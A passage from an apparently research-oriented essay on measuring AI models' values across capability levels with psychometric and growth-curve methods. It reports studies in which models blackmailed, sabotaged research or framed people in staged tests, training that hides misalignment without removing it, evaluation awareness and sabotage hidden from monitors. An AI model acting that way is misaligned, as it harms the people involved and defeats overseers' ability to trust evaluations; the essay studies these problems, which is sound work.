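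x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the trait and b is response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the question. The value of k is +1 for items such as "I worry about things" and −1 for reversed items such as "I keep my cool".

Reversed items let researchers separate trait from bias. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both of those statements, half the difference between the answers is zero, so the trait estimate stays at the midpoint of 3. The average is 4, one point above the midpoint, so the bias estimate is 1. An instrument without reversed items would have recorded this model as anxious.

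Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models across the five personality traits, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people in a sample of 20,993. Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Behavioural tasks did no better than questionnaires. For instance, a model that always picks option B appears to like risk if B is always the gamble. The models' answers looked highly consistent on instruments with few or no reversed items, but the consistency fell to about zero on balanced instruments.

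Response bias matters for tracking values because it acts as an intercept that differs between models. Meyer and colleagues found less bias in the proprietary models, which were the most capable in their sample, but only a weak, statistically insignificant decline with size among the open models. If bias shrinks as capability grows, scores on an unbalanced test will change even when the trait does not. The direction of the change is hard to predict because some models lean towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom.

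The percentages describe differences between models, so they would not reveal a trait that all 56 models shared equally. The study covers personality and risk, but values such as honesty might behave differently.

Other work finds that items on these tests don't relate to traits or to each other as they do in people, which is a failure at the configural or metric level. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. An item about being inventive had an estimated loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in people, so the trait explained about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers to that item and 36% in people's. Lin cites an analysis in which items grouped mainly by whether they were reversed and hardly by topic.

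Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the differences in their scores. Models at one end tended to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and those at the other preferred statements that sound socially desirable. Two models from the same company could be far apart on this dimension, with GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro at −10.34, the lowest of all. Someone who compared these two on questionnaires about empathy and mindfulness might report two differences in character when both came from a single difference in answering style.

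### Tests made for AI systems

These results may come from flaws in the instruments. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body and a social life. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or need different tests. Sühr and colleagues argue for traits and items developed specifically for AI.

Contreras (2026) tested this reply in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers fell into five groups that replicated well: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five qualities.

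The average correlation between what models reported about themselves and how people rated their behaviour was 0.09, with verbosity a partial exception at 0.40. Human raters and AI judges agreed moderately well with each other (0.51 on average), so the ratings were not simply noise. Claude Opus 4.6's answers described it as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated its behaviour as slightly more guarded than average. The structure was also less solid than the replication suggests. It fitted the data poorly in a stricter statistical test, and the models' ranking on items that asked directly about a tendency was unrelated to their ranking on items that described a scenario. Better vocabulary therefore does not make self-reports match behaviour, although tests based on behaviour could still work.

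Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, base their tests on choices. They point out that more of a tendency isn't always better. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot, but the middle option is worth the most on average. They therefore give each item a band of suitable levels, from b_l to b_u, and model the chance of success as

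P = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where θ is the system's tendency, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharp the edges of the band are, and A scales the peak to 1.

The bands come from a written rubric that a language model applies to each item. This helps long-term tracking, because the scale does not depend on which systems are in the sample and need not shift when new ones are added. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark also predicted behaviour on tasks the team had held back. But the team produced those tendencies by prompting the models to lean one way or the other, so the measure may not detect motivations that persist without such prompts.

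*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 tendencies, all on a scale from −3 to +3, with 8,376 items. A second language model judged the items without seeing their intended bands. It chose exactly the same band for 30.5% of them, and for 83.2% both ends of its band were within one level of the intended ones. The team has not yet used the battery to measure any AI system, and no one has yet shown that the common scale works equally well for weak and strong models.

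### Passing for lack of ability

A weak model may also pass a test because it cannot carry out the bad act. Child psychologists see the same pattern in lying, which probably becomes more common between preschool and the first years of school, as children get better at understanding what others believe and controlling their own responses. A three-year-old's lack of convincing lies is therefore poor evidence of honesty.

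In the simplest model,

rate of bad acts = ability × willingness,

where ability is the chance that an attempt succeeds and willingness is the chance that the system makes one. Suppose willingness is 40% throughout. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will commit the act in 0.4% of trials, and a test of 100 trials will record none at all about two times in three. If a successor succeeds 90% of the time, the rate will jump to 36%. The developer would see a safe model followed by a dangerous one, although the motivation never changed.

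In the measurement equation, ability is the loading. When it is close to zero, the score hardly depends on motivation, so even a very precise test provides almost no information about it. This undermines the case for testing early, because the inability that makes a weak system safe to test also makes its good scores less informative. A developer can estimate ability separately by instructing the model to carry out the act and measuring how often it succeeds. Dividing the rate of bad acts by that success rate gives an estimate of willingness, but a very unreliable one if ability is low. Recording failed attempts also helps, since a clumsy attempt is still evidence of willingness.

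Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid the problem by making their items so easy that ability hardly matters. Each question has one option for each direction of the tendency and a third that no strongly inclined system should choose, which lowers the score of a system that answers at random. Easy items can show whether a weak model will tell a simple lie for gain, but not whether it would hide sabotage from a monitor, because no easy version of that task exists. A developer has to assume heterotypic continuity to infer the sabotage from the lie, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

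### Training on the test

A test can also lose its meaning when developers train on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test put the model in three staged situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

The team first generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well, but its misconduct rate on the test fell only to 15%. Training on better responses, which more often discussed the ethics of the situation, lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling this data lowered it to about 1%. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues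 call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

The result was different when they trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations are quite unlike the test, where the model itself faces the dilemma and acts through software tools. Three million tokens of advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit. The same fall in the measured rate was therefore good evidence of improvement after training on advice, but poor evidence after training on test-like data.

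Two of Anthropic's released models are a real example of the raised intercept. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like those in the tests, reached a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had not, scored 0% on the same family of tests. The two models look equally well behaved by these scores, but in situations far from Sonnet 4.5's training, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

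The same research shows how a test can become too narrow as systems change. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame the original misconduct on gaps in safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That training had been enough while people used the models mainly for conversation. A developer who kept only the test items suitable for every generation of models would have kept the chat questions and missed the failures that came with tool use.

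A test can leak even if no one deliberately trains a model on it, because once a company publishes the test, descriptions of it can enter the text on which later models train. Partly for this reason, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining predated publication. Later models may recognise the scenario, and awareness that they are being evaluated can then change their behaviour.

### Linking tests across capability levels

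Developmental scaling could in principle connect a test for weak models to a harder one for strong models. The shared items would have to be easy enough that a weak model's failures reflect its tendencies, yet tempting enough to reveal something about a strong model. Both models' training data would also have to exclude these items. This last requirement conflicts with the method, which depends on reusing items. Developers could keep the shared items secret and give them only to models running on their own computers, but they would also have to keep the items and transcripts out of all later training data.

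Next, researchers would have to check that the shared items kept their meaning. Two studies of ability tests suggest how to begin:

- *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used a standard method for finding items that work differently in different groups of people, but with families of models as the groups. The method compares members of different groups who have similar total scores, and looks for items on which they still differ. Bands of capability could take the place of the families.
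- *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) needed links between versions of a benchmark in different languages. It used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least from language to language.

Both methods find items that behave differently from the rest, so neither would detect a shift that affected every item equally, such as a new habit of giving cautious answers.

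Small samples are another obstacle. Petersen and colleagues had 231 children, while Contreras had only 25 models for 240 directly worded items and so had to rely on replication. Asking one model the same question a hundred times does not enlarge the sample, since all the answers come from the same individual. Repeated training runs would add individuals, but few outside the large companies could afford them for capable models.

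Errors also accumulate as more tests are linked. The children in Petersen's study changed forms once, but AI developers might need a new test for every generation. If each link has an independent standard error of s, a chain of k links has a standard error of s√k. Comparing the first generation to the tenth takes nine links, so an error of 0.1 per link becomes 0.3 overall. The same bias at every link would grow faster, to nine times its original size.

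AI researchers can intervene on the systems they study, an advantage over child psychologists that Sühr and colleagues emphasise. A team could train a deliberate change of values into copies of an early and a late checkpoint, then measure how far the test score moves in each. If it moved by 0.8 points in the early copy and 0.4 in the late one, the loading would seem to have halved. That conclusion assumes that the training changed the motivation equally in both copies, which the team would have to support with other evidence, such as long observation of the copies' behaviour. Even a perfect result would establish only metric invariance. To check the intercept, researchers would need a weak system and a strong one that they already knew had the same motivation.

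## Growth-curve models

Once a test gives comparable scores at every capability level, a developer can ask whether the scores are rising or falling and what they will be at the next level. A few scores from one system are rarely enough to tell, because chance alone can make a short series rise or fall. Psychologists have the same problem with a child's yearly scores, and often address it by fitting a growth-curve model, which estimates a line for each child and uses the other children's scores to judge how far to trust that line.

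### The two-level model

At the first level, an individual's score is a starting level, plus a rate of change multiplied by time, plus error:

y_i(t) = a_i + b_i t + e_i(t)

At the second level, the starting levels and rates of change vary around population averages:

a_i = α + u_i
b_i = β + v_i

| Symbol | Name | In a study of children | In a study of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_i | Intercept | Child's score at the first age tested | System's score at the lowest capability tested |
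| b_i | Slope | Change per year | Change per capability level |
| e_i(t) | Error | A bad week, or a parent's mood when rating | Chance variation in the system's answers |
| α, β | Average intercept and slope | Typical course of a child | Typical course of a system |
| u_i | Random intercept | How far this child starts from the average | How far this system starts from the average |
| v_i | Random slope | How far this child's rate of change differs from the average | How far this system's rate of change differs from the average |

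"Random" here means the model treats u_i and v_i as draws from a distribution, usually a bell-shaped one. The model estimates how much each varies, whether they are correlated, and how large the errors are. *Latent Growth Curve Models* (Preacher, 2010) describes a version in which the intercept and slope are latent variables inferred from the repeated scores. For straight lines, this version gives the same results as the two equations above.

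Growth-curve models can include individuals who were tested on different schedules. *Charting the trajectories of adopted children's emotional and behavioral problems* measured time as age in years because the adopted children entered the study at different ages. AI researchers could likewise combine data from systems whose developers saved checkpoints at different capability levels.

An early check of a system's values estimates the intercept. The claim that those values will persist is mainly about the slope, and about whether a straight line will continue to describe the system.

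### Separating change from noise

Suppose researchers test many children at ages 6, 7 and 8 and fit a line to each child's three scores. The fitted slopes will differ even if all the children are really changing at the same rate, because errors tilt the lines. The variance the researchers see is

variance of fitted slopes = τ² + σ²/S,

where τ² is the variance of the true slopes, σ² is the variance of the errors, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the test dates and their midpoint. For three yearly tests, S = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The scatter of scores around each child's own line shows how large the errors are. If σ² is 4, errors alone give the fitted slopes a variance of 2. If the fitted slopes actually have a variance of 3, the true slopes must have a variance of 1.

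The model then pulls each child's slope towards the average, and pulls harder when the data are noisier. In the simplest case, where time runs from the middle test and intercepts are unrelated to slopes, the estimate is

estimated slope = β + r × (fitted slope − β), with r = τ² / (τ² + σ²/S).

In the example, r is one third. If a child's scores rise by 2 points a year in a population whose scores fall by 1, the model estimates the child's slope as −1 + (1/3 × 3) = 0, treating the apparent rise as mostly noise. With five yearly tests, S is 10 and r is 0.71, so the same fitted slope gives an estimate of about 1.1.

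Researchers need at least three waves of testing to fit a growth-curve model. *Statistical points and pitfalls*, a guide to growth modelling, explains that two waves show how much a score changed but not the shape of the change. A line also passes exactly through any two points, leaving no scatter for estimating the errors. There is no fixed minimum number of individuals, but *Identifying distinct trajectories of change in anhedonia during psychological treatment for depression* cites guidance that about 200 are typically enough for stable estimates.

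Adding individuals does not make up for having too few waves. In *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, Parsons and McCormick (2024) simulated 1,000 samples of 200 people with known slopes, with noise accounting for half the variance of every score. Estimates of the average slope were correct on average, even with only two waves. Estimates of individual slopes were much less accurate. In a typical sample, they correlated with the true slopes at 0.41 with two waves and 0.57 with three, sharing only 17% and 32% of their variance. Increasing each sample to 2,000 people did not improve these typical figures, but adding waves did.

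Developers usually want to know about one particular system. Three checkpoints from each of many models could show whether values drift on average, but they would be weak evidence about any single model. A developer would also need many checkpoints of the model in question.

### Conduct problems from age 4 to 16

Pingault, Rijsdijk and colleagues (2015), in *Developmentally dynamic genome*, fitted a growth-curve model to data on 10,038 pairs of twins born in England and Wales. Parents rated the children's conduct problems at ages 4, 7, 12 and 16, using five questions about tantrums, disobedience, fighting, lying and stealing. A straight line adequately described the change in average scores, which fell by 0.68 points per decade, from 2.04 at age 4 to 1.23 at age 16.

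The slopes had a variance of 0.71, or a standard deviation of 0.84 points per decade. If they follow a bell curve, about one child in five got worse while the average child improved. Children who started with more problems tended to improve faster (the correlation between intercept and slope was −0.49), perhaps partly because a child who starts near zero has little room to improve. Together, the intercepts and slopes explained 17% of the variation in the twins' self-reported delinquency at 16, in the 1,099 pairs who answered those questions.

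Pingault and colleagues compared identical with non-identical twins and estimated that genetic differences explained 78% of the variation in starting level and 73% of the variation in slope. Most of the genetic influence on the slope was unrelated to the genetic influence on the starting level, so much of what made a four-year-old difficult did not determine whether the child would improve. Nobody knows whether AI systems are similar, but if they are, a good early score is weak evidence about later change.

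Jia-Richards, Versace and colleagues (2024), in *Facets of trait impulsivity and their relationships to developmental trajectories*, also found that slopes are harder to predict than starting levels. They followed 11,874 American children for two years from age 9 or 10. On a different and longer checklist, the average score began at 4.44 and fell by 0.21 points a year. Five measures of impulsivity taken at the start explained 5.1% of the variation in starting level but only 1.4% of the variation in slope. Children who scored higher on the two measures that mattered, acting rashly when upset and acting without thinking, improved faster, although the team had expected more impulsive children to improve more slowly.

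Slopes do not always vary noticeably. *Economic Deprivation and Its Effects on Childhood Conduct Problems* followed children from age 4 to 6 and found an average slope of −0.174, with no statistically significant differences between children. When children change at about the same rate, researchers can predict a new child's course from those they have already followed. Such predictions become less accurate as the spread of slopes (the variance of v_i) grows. The same applies when researchers use earlier AI models to predict how a new one will change.

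### Model families in place of children

AI researchers have fitted very similar equations, with model families in place of children and model size in place of age. The outcome is usually the probability, p, of a correct answer. A straight line fitted to p would eventually go below 0 or above 1, so they fit the line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, did this for a benchmark of exam questions in 91 languages. Leaving out terms for the language and the individual question, their model for family f is

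log-odds of a correct answer = (α + u_f) + (β + v_f) × log(number of parameters).

The average slope was 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.73, so larger models did better. The slopes of the individual families differed widely:

| Family | Number of models | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 |
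| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 |

If the logarithms are natural, making a model ten times larger multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 in the Apertus family and 3.7 in the Gemma family. But four of the six families have only two models, too few to separate a family's slope from noise without using data from the other families. The team had to leave out another family, Tiny Aya, because all four of its models were the same size. The Gemma group includes a model from an earlier generation, so its slope partly reflects changes in training.

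Cai, Cui and colleagues worked with far more families. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text in its training data. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted one to 285 models from 170 families, using scores on 12 benchmarks. They assumed that a few unobserved skills lie behind the scores, much as one trait lies behind the items of a questionnaire. In simplified form,

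skill of model i in family f = α_f + β_1 log(size) + β_2 log(training text) + β_3 log(size) × log(training text).

Each benchmark score then depends on the skills through loadings like those in the measurement equation. Four skills were enough to describe the data: mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning and logical reasoning.

In this model each family has its own intercept, α_f, but all families share the same slopes. With 285 models in 170 families, most families have too few models to estimate a separate slope for each family. Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work. They report that an earlier method, with a separate coefficient for every combination of family and benchmark, fitted poorly and predicted weakly.

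Both studies track capability, which developers try to increase with every larger model. There is less reason to expect a motivation to move steadily in one direction. Two details in Cai and colleagues' work suggest that values would be harder to predict. Instruction following, the skill closest to a disposition, depended least on size and data, and they attribute this to post-training. They also put a fine-tuned model and its base model in different families because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. *Value Drifts* found that models' stances changed most during fine-tuning.

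The closest work on dispositions uses regression but does not estimate individual growth curves. *Propensity Inference* (2026) sorted models into four capability bands and measured how much 12 features of a situation changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Instructions about pursuing goals or acting independently affected the rate in every band, while conflicts between goals had a larger effect on the more capable models. A single trend line fitted to overall rates of unsanctioned behaviour could miss this pattern, because the rate at each capability level would depend on how many of the test situations contained a goal conflict.

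*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) shows how having few individuals affects the statistics. It tested whether a model's capability tier predicted a particular failure in its advice, but had only three to seven models per tier. The analysis included a random intercept for each scenario but not for each model, on the grounds that a model intercept would overlap with the tiers and make the test too conservative. Without a model intercept, however, if one model has an unusual habit, the analysis counts its many answers as separate evidence about the whole tier, which makes differences between tiers look more certain than they are.

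### Extrapolating from five flat scores

An invented example shows what a fitted line can say about a capability level that no one has tested. Suppose a developer tests a system at five levels and finds these rates of bad actions:

| Capability level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Log-odds | −3.892 | −3.999 | −3.842 | −3.944 | −3.892 |

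The best straight line through the log-odds is

log-odds = −3.930 + 0.0055 × level,

which is almost flat. At level 8 it gives −3.886, or a rate of 2.0%. The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.068. The standard error of a prediction at level 8 is

0.068 × √(1 + 1/5 + (8 − 3)²/10) = 0.13,

where the last term grows with distance from the middle of the data. Five points and two estimated parameters leave three degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, from −4.305 to −3.468. Converted back, this is a rate between 1.3% and 3.0%.

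The noise estimate behind that interval comes from how closely the five points lie to the line. If each rate came from 1,000 trials, the close fit would be partly luck, and an interval calculated from the counts of bad actions (20, 18, 21, 19 and 20) would be roughly 1.0% to 4.1%. A developer might find either interval reassuring.

Now consider a different curve:

log-odds = −3.914 + c × max(0, level − 6)

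This curve is flat at about 2.0% up to level 6 and then rises by c per level. It fits the five points almost as well as the sloping line (sums of squared errors of 0.0143 and 0.0140, respectively). The fit is the same for every value of c, because the term containing c is zero at every level the developer has tested. If c is 1.5, the system behaves badly 8% of the time at level 7 and 29% of the time at level 8. A million more trials at levels 1 to 5 would narrow the interval around the straight line but give no information about c.

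The 95% interval covers errors in the height and tilt of the line but takes for granted that the line is straight. That assumption carries more of the risk than anything the interval includes. Adding a single term for gentle curvature is enough to show this:

| Level | 95% interval, straight line | 95% interval, curvature allowed | Flat to level 6, then steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5% to 2.7% | 0.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% |
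| 7 | 1.4% to 2.9% | 0.5% to 8.6% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 1.3% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 18% | 29% |

The choice of curve shape matters moderately one level beyond the data. Three levels beyond, it matters more than everything else combined, and even the interval that allows for curvature excludes the steep curve. Early-warning models try to answer the separate question of whether a system shows any warning signs before such a steep turn.

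Child researchers often fit straight lines too. *The Optimal Starting Model to Search for the Accurate Growth Trajectory* reviewed studies in developmental psychology and found that they averaged 4.4 waves of data collection. Of 37 studies that used latent growth models, 24 fitted a straight line. With so few waves, researchers can easily miss a bend, but this does limited harm when they only describe the ages they have observed. A developer who uses the line to justify building a more capable system is extrapolating beyond the observed data.

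### Norms from children who have grown up

Child researchers can also look ahead with more confidence because other children have already reached the later ages. *Pathways to deviance* (Bongers, 2004) used a study that began in 1983 with 2,076 Dutch children aged 4 to 16. Parents rated the children's behaviour every two years until 1991, and researchers saw the participants again in 1997, when they were 18 to 30. Bongers used these records to estimate the normal course of behaviour problems between ages 4 and 18, and could compare different courses with adult outcomes. If a seven-year-old's problems are increasing today, a psychologist can check how problems commonly changed in earlier children up to age 16, instead of just extending that child's current trend.

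To create population norms, researchers find the scores that divide children of each age into tenths. They can then see which tenth a new child falls into. *Predictive Model Construction for Social–Emotional Competence of Toddlers in Shanghai, China* set its at-risk threshold this way for each month of age. Because its data came from 2011 to 2019, it also compared three shorter periods to see whether the norms had shifted.

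Conduct problems normally decline, so Pingault and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a failure to decline as a sign of vulnerability, whatever the child's starting level. The invented system's steady 2% is similarly ambiguous without norms. The system is doing badly if comparable systems usually improve as they become more capable, and well if they usually get worse.

The reference group also has to be suitable. *A longitudinal comparison of emotional, behavioral and attention problems* compared 397 autistic children with 884 children from the general population. The autistic children had more problems, but the gap was much smaller after the researchers adjusted for IQ and sex. Developers would similarly have to adjust for model size and training recipe.

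Good norms take a long time to build. *Neuroimaging brain growth charts* contrasts more than 200 years of work on charts of physical growth with the lack of population references for brain development. No such charts exist yet for values in AI systems, but developers could start building them by giving the same test to many models at many capability levels. The charts would help a company whose models are a year behind the leaders, since it could compare each new model with those that had already reached the same capability level.

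They could not do the same for the leading model. A frontier model is, by definition, more capable than its predecessors, so no earlier system has reached its level and gone on to show what happens next. It is like the first child ever to reach 12, whose doctor has excellent records, but only of children up to 11. Data from more models at lower levels would make the existing records more precise but would not extend them to the frontier model's level.

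### How far a stable slope can reach

A defender of the persistence claim can reply that a flat record is evidence over short steps, so assuming complete ignorance about the next level is too pessimistic. If the slope has stayed near zero in many families, across different companies and recipes, a sudden turn at the very next level would be surprising. Similarly, the doctor in the example would be right to expect a twelve-year-old to resemble an eleven-year-old.

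The results on capability partly support this. Cai and colleagues held out some large models when fitting their scaling law, kept smaller models from the same families, and calculated 95% intervals for the held-out models' scores. Nearly all the intervals contained the true scores, including those for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is almost nine times the size of the 8-billion-parameter version. But models of similar size from other families stayed in the data, so the law was predicting one family's performance in a range that other families had already covered, as a psychologist does with norms. When Cai and colleagues used the law to recommend how to allocate a computing budget, they capped model size at 180 billion parameters and training text at 15 trillion tokens to stay within the observed range.

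To imitate a frontier prediction, researchers would have to hide every model above some capability level, from all families, and predict those models from the rest. They could repeat this at several cut-off points and record how often the prediction intervals missed the true value. The results would support predictions only up to the longest step beyond the cut-off at which about 95% of the intervals still contained the true value. This test needs many families, because even if none of 20 independent families produced a surprise, the true rate of surprises could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure below 5% would take 59 independent families without a surprise. Families that share data and training methods are not independent, so the real requirement is higher.

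The defender also needs the slope to be stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared capability with safety among models from the same organisation. The correlations averaged close to zero (−0.14 for a measure of misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks), but their direction varied between organisations. In growth-curve terms, β may be near zero while v_i varies considerably. The average would then be a poor guide to a new company's models, and the developer would have to rely mainly on that company's own record.

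Suppose the slope really has been stable. How quickly the uncertainty grows depends on how sharply the slope can change from one level to the next. If it can change by at most δ per level, then after h levels the log-odds can depart from the old line by at most

δ × (1 + 2 + … + h) = δ × h(h + 1)/2.

A developer might set δ to 0.3 because no earlier family had shown a larger change. Starting from a flat rate of 2%, the rate could then reach 2.7% after one level, 4.8% after two and 11% after three. Because the bound comes from past systems, the argument still assumes that the next system's curve will not bend more sharply than any before it.

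A reasonable limit is therefore to extrapolate one step, no larger than the steps between the levels already tested, and to test again before the next. The training recipe should also stay much the same, because a new recipe can change the intercept as well as the slope. Two steps might be defensible if the back-tests had covered predictions that far ahead and the harm from being wrong were small. At three steps, the assumed shape of the curve determines the prediction. Anthropic's limit of pretraining gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power is one step if successive tested models differed by a factor of about five, and more than two steps if they differed by a factor of only two.

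## What repeated measurement has found about values across training and scale

Growth-curve models require repeated scores from the same systems, and few teams have collected such scores for values. Most existing records cover small open models during one or two stages of training. These records still show when expressed values change and, in some experiments, what changes them.

### Stances on contested topics

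*Value Drifts* comes closest to a longitudinal study of children. Its team followed four models through post-training: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The test questions came from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project. The team discarded purely factual prompts, such as a request for the current immigration rate, and kept questions that call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration. The final test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics.

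At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities for each topic. If v_t(s) is the average probability of stance s at checkpoint t, then

drift magnitude = v_end(s) − v_start(s)

drift time = (steps until v(s) comes within the 95% confidence interval of its peak or low point) / (total steps in the stage).

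Despite their names, both measure changes in expressed values, not in motivation. GPT-4o's scoring seems dependable. Two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of the 100 answers they checked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for 93% of 25,000 answers.

The team fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. The probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, essentially all of it within the first 9% of training steps. The shift may have finished even sooner, because the run lasted about 6,000 steps and had a checkpoint only every 500, so 9% is about the earliest the team could have seen it.

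The same base model changed differently when the team fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model had generated. Neutral answers on immigration rose by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. In both cases, the model moved towards the stances in its training data, although neither dataset was meant to instil opinions. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals, so some of the neutrality the model learned may be a tendency to refuse.

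### Preference pairs with and without a contrast in values

The team next trained the fine-tuned models on standard preference data with three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO) skip the reward model and directly make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs, the probability of a supportive answer changed as follows:

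| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The team describes the changes as minimal to none, which fits some results better than others. The team counts Alpaca's 0.15 shift on immigration as an effect of fine-tuning, yet SimPO's shift on climate change is larger. DPO barely changed support, but it lowered neutral answers by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three topics and raised opposition by 0.06 to 0.10.

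To explain why the shifts were not larger, the team looked at the preference pairs. DPO's training signal depends on the quantity

β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))],

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant. As a simplification, suppose each logarithm is the sum of a part that depends on the answer's style and a part that depends on its stance. If both answers take the same stance, the stance parts cancel and DPO can change only the style. Most pairs in the standard datasets are like this. They differ in length, tone or wording, but hardly at all in values.

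The team tested this explanation by creating pairs of answers with a large value gap. Another model wrote one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The team trained some copies of the smallest Llama model to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing answers. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO left support unchanged, probably because it penalises the model for departing from its starting point. The shifts were larger when the team loosened this penalty. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main stance.

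The model's stances therefore stayed stable under ordinary preference data largely because of the data itself and, for PPO, the penalty. The stances could still change, although those the model already held affected how far DPO could move it.

Training a model on pairs of answers that contrast in values doesn't always change its responses much. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) took existing preference pairs in which only one answer expressed a certain value, such as honesty or privacy, and used DPO to favour that answer. They did this for 15 values in eight models. The share of responses expressing the target value rose from 1.4–1.9% to 5.4–10.5% in base models, but only from about 3% to about 4% in models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes values harder to change, but a stronger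 intervention might have had more effect. Arora and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each network, and the answers in their pairs may have differed less sharply than answers written for the purpose.

### Safety values in Olmo 3

Preference optimization can also reverse the effects of supervised fine-tuning. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels traced the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from Ai2, across post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during direct preference optimization (DPO). Someone who tested the model only between these two stages would have overestimated how much weight the finished model gives to safety.

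Sun and colleagues could predict much of the later change from the preference dataset, without training the model on it. For each pair of answers, they compared the network's internal activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one. They then measured how far the difference pointed in a direction associated with a particular value. In simplified form,

predicted change in value k = average over pairs of (h_preferred − h_rejected) · d_k,

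where h is the internal activity and d_k is the direction for value k. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the changes that DPO actually produced. The formula is close to a numerical version of the value gap, because the predicted change is zero when the two answers do not differ along d_k.

However, most of the change in values came from the model becoming less likely to refuse requests. If a test treats refusal as the response that best respects copyright, privacy and child safety, a model that refuses less often will score lower on all three, even though only one habit has changed. Sun and colleagues think their method mostly detected this change in refusals.

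Refusals may also explain the apparent conflict between this result and *Value Drifts*. Many of the neutral answers in WildChat were refusals, and DPO reduced neutral answers on all three topics in the table. In both studies, DPO may have made the models less likely to refuse a question while changing their opinions much less. This is only a plausible reading, because the two teams used different models, data and tests.

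### Five post-training paths

Real models go through several training stages, and their order may matter. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared five paths in October. All began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question), or with both in either order.

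The training data came from American opinion surveys. The team chose questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and made 11 datasets in which the share of answers from one group ran from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and calculated

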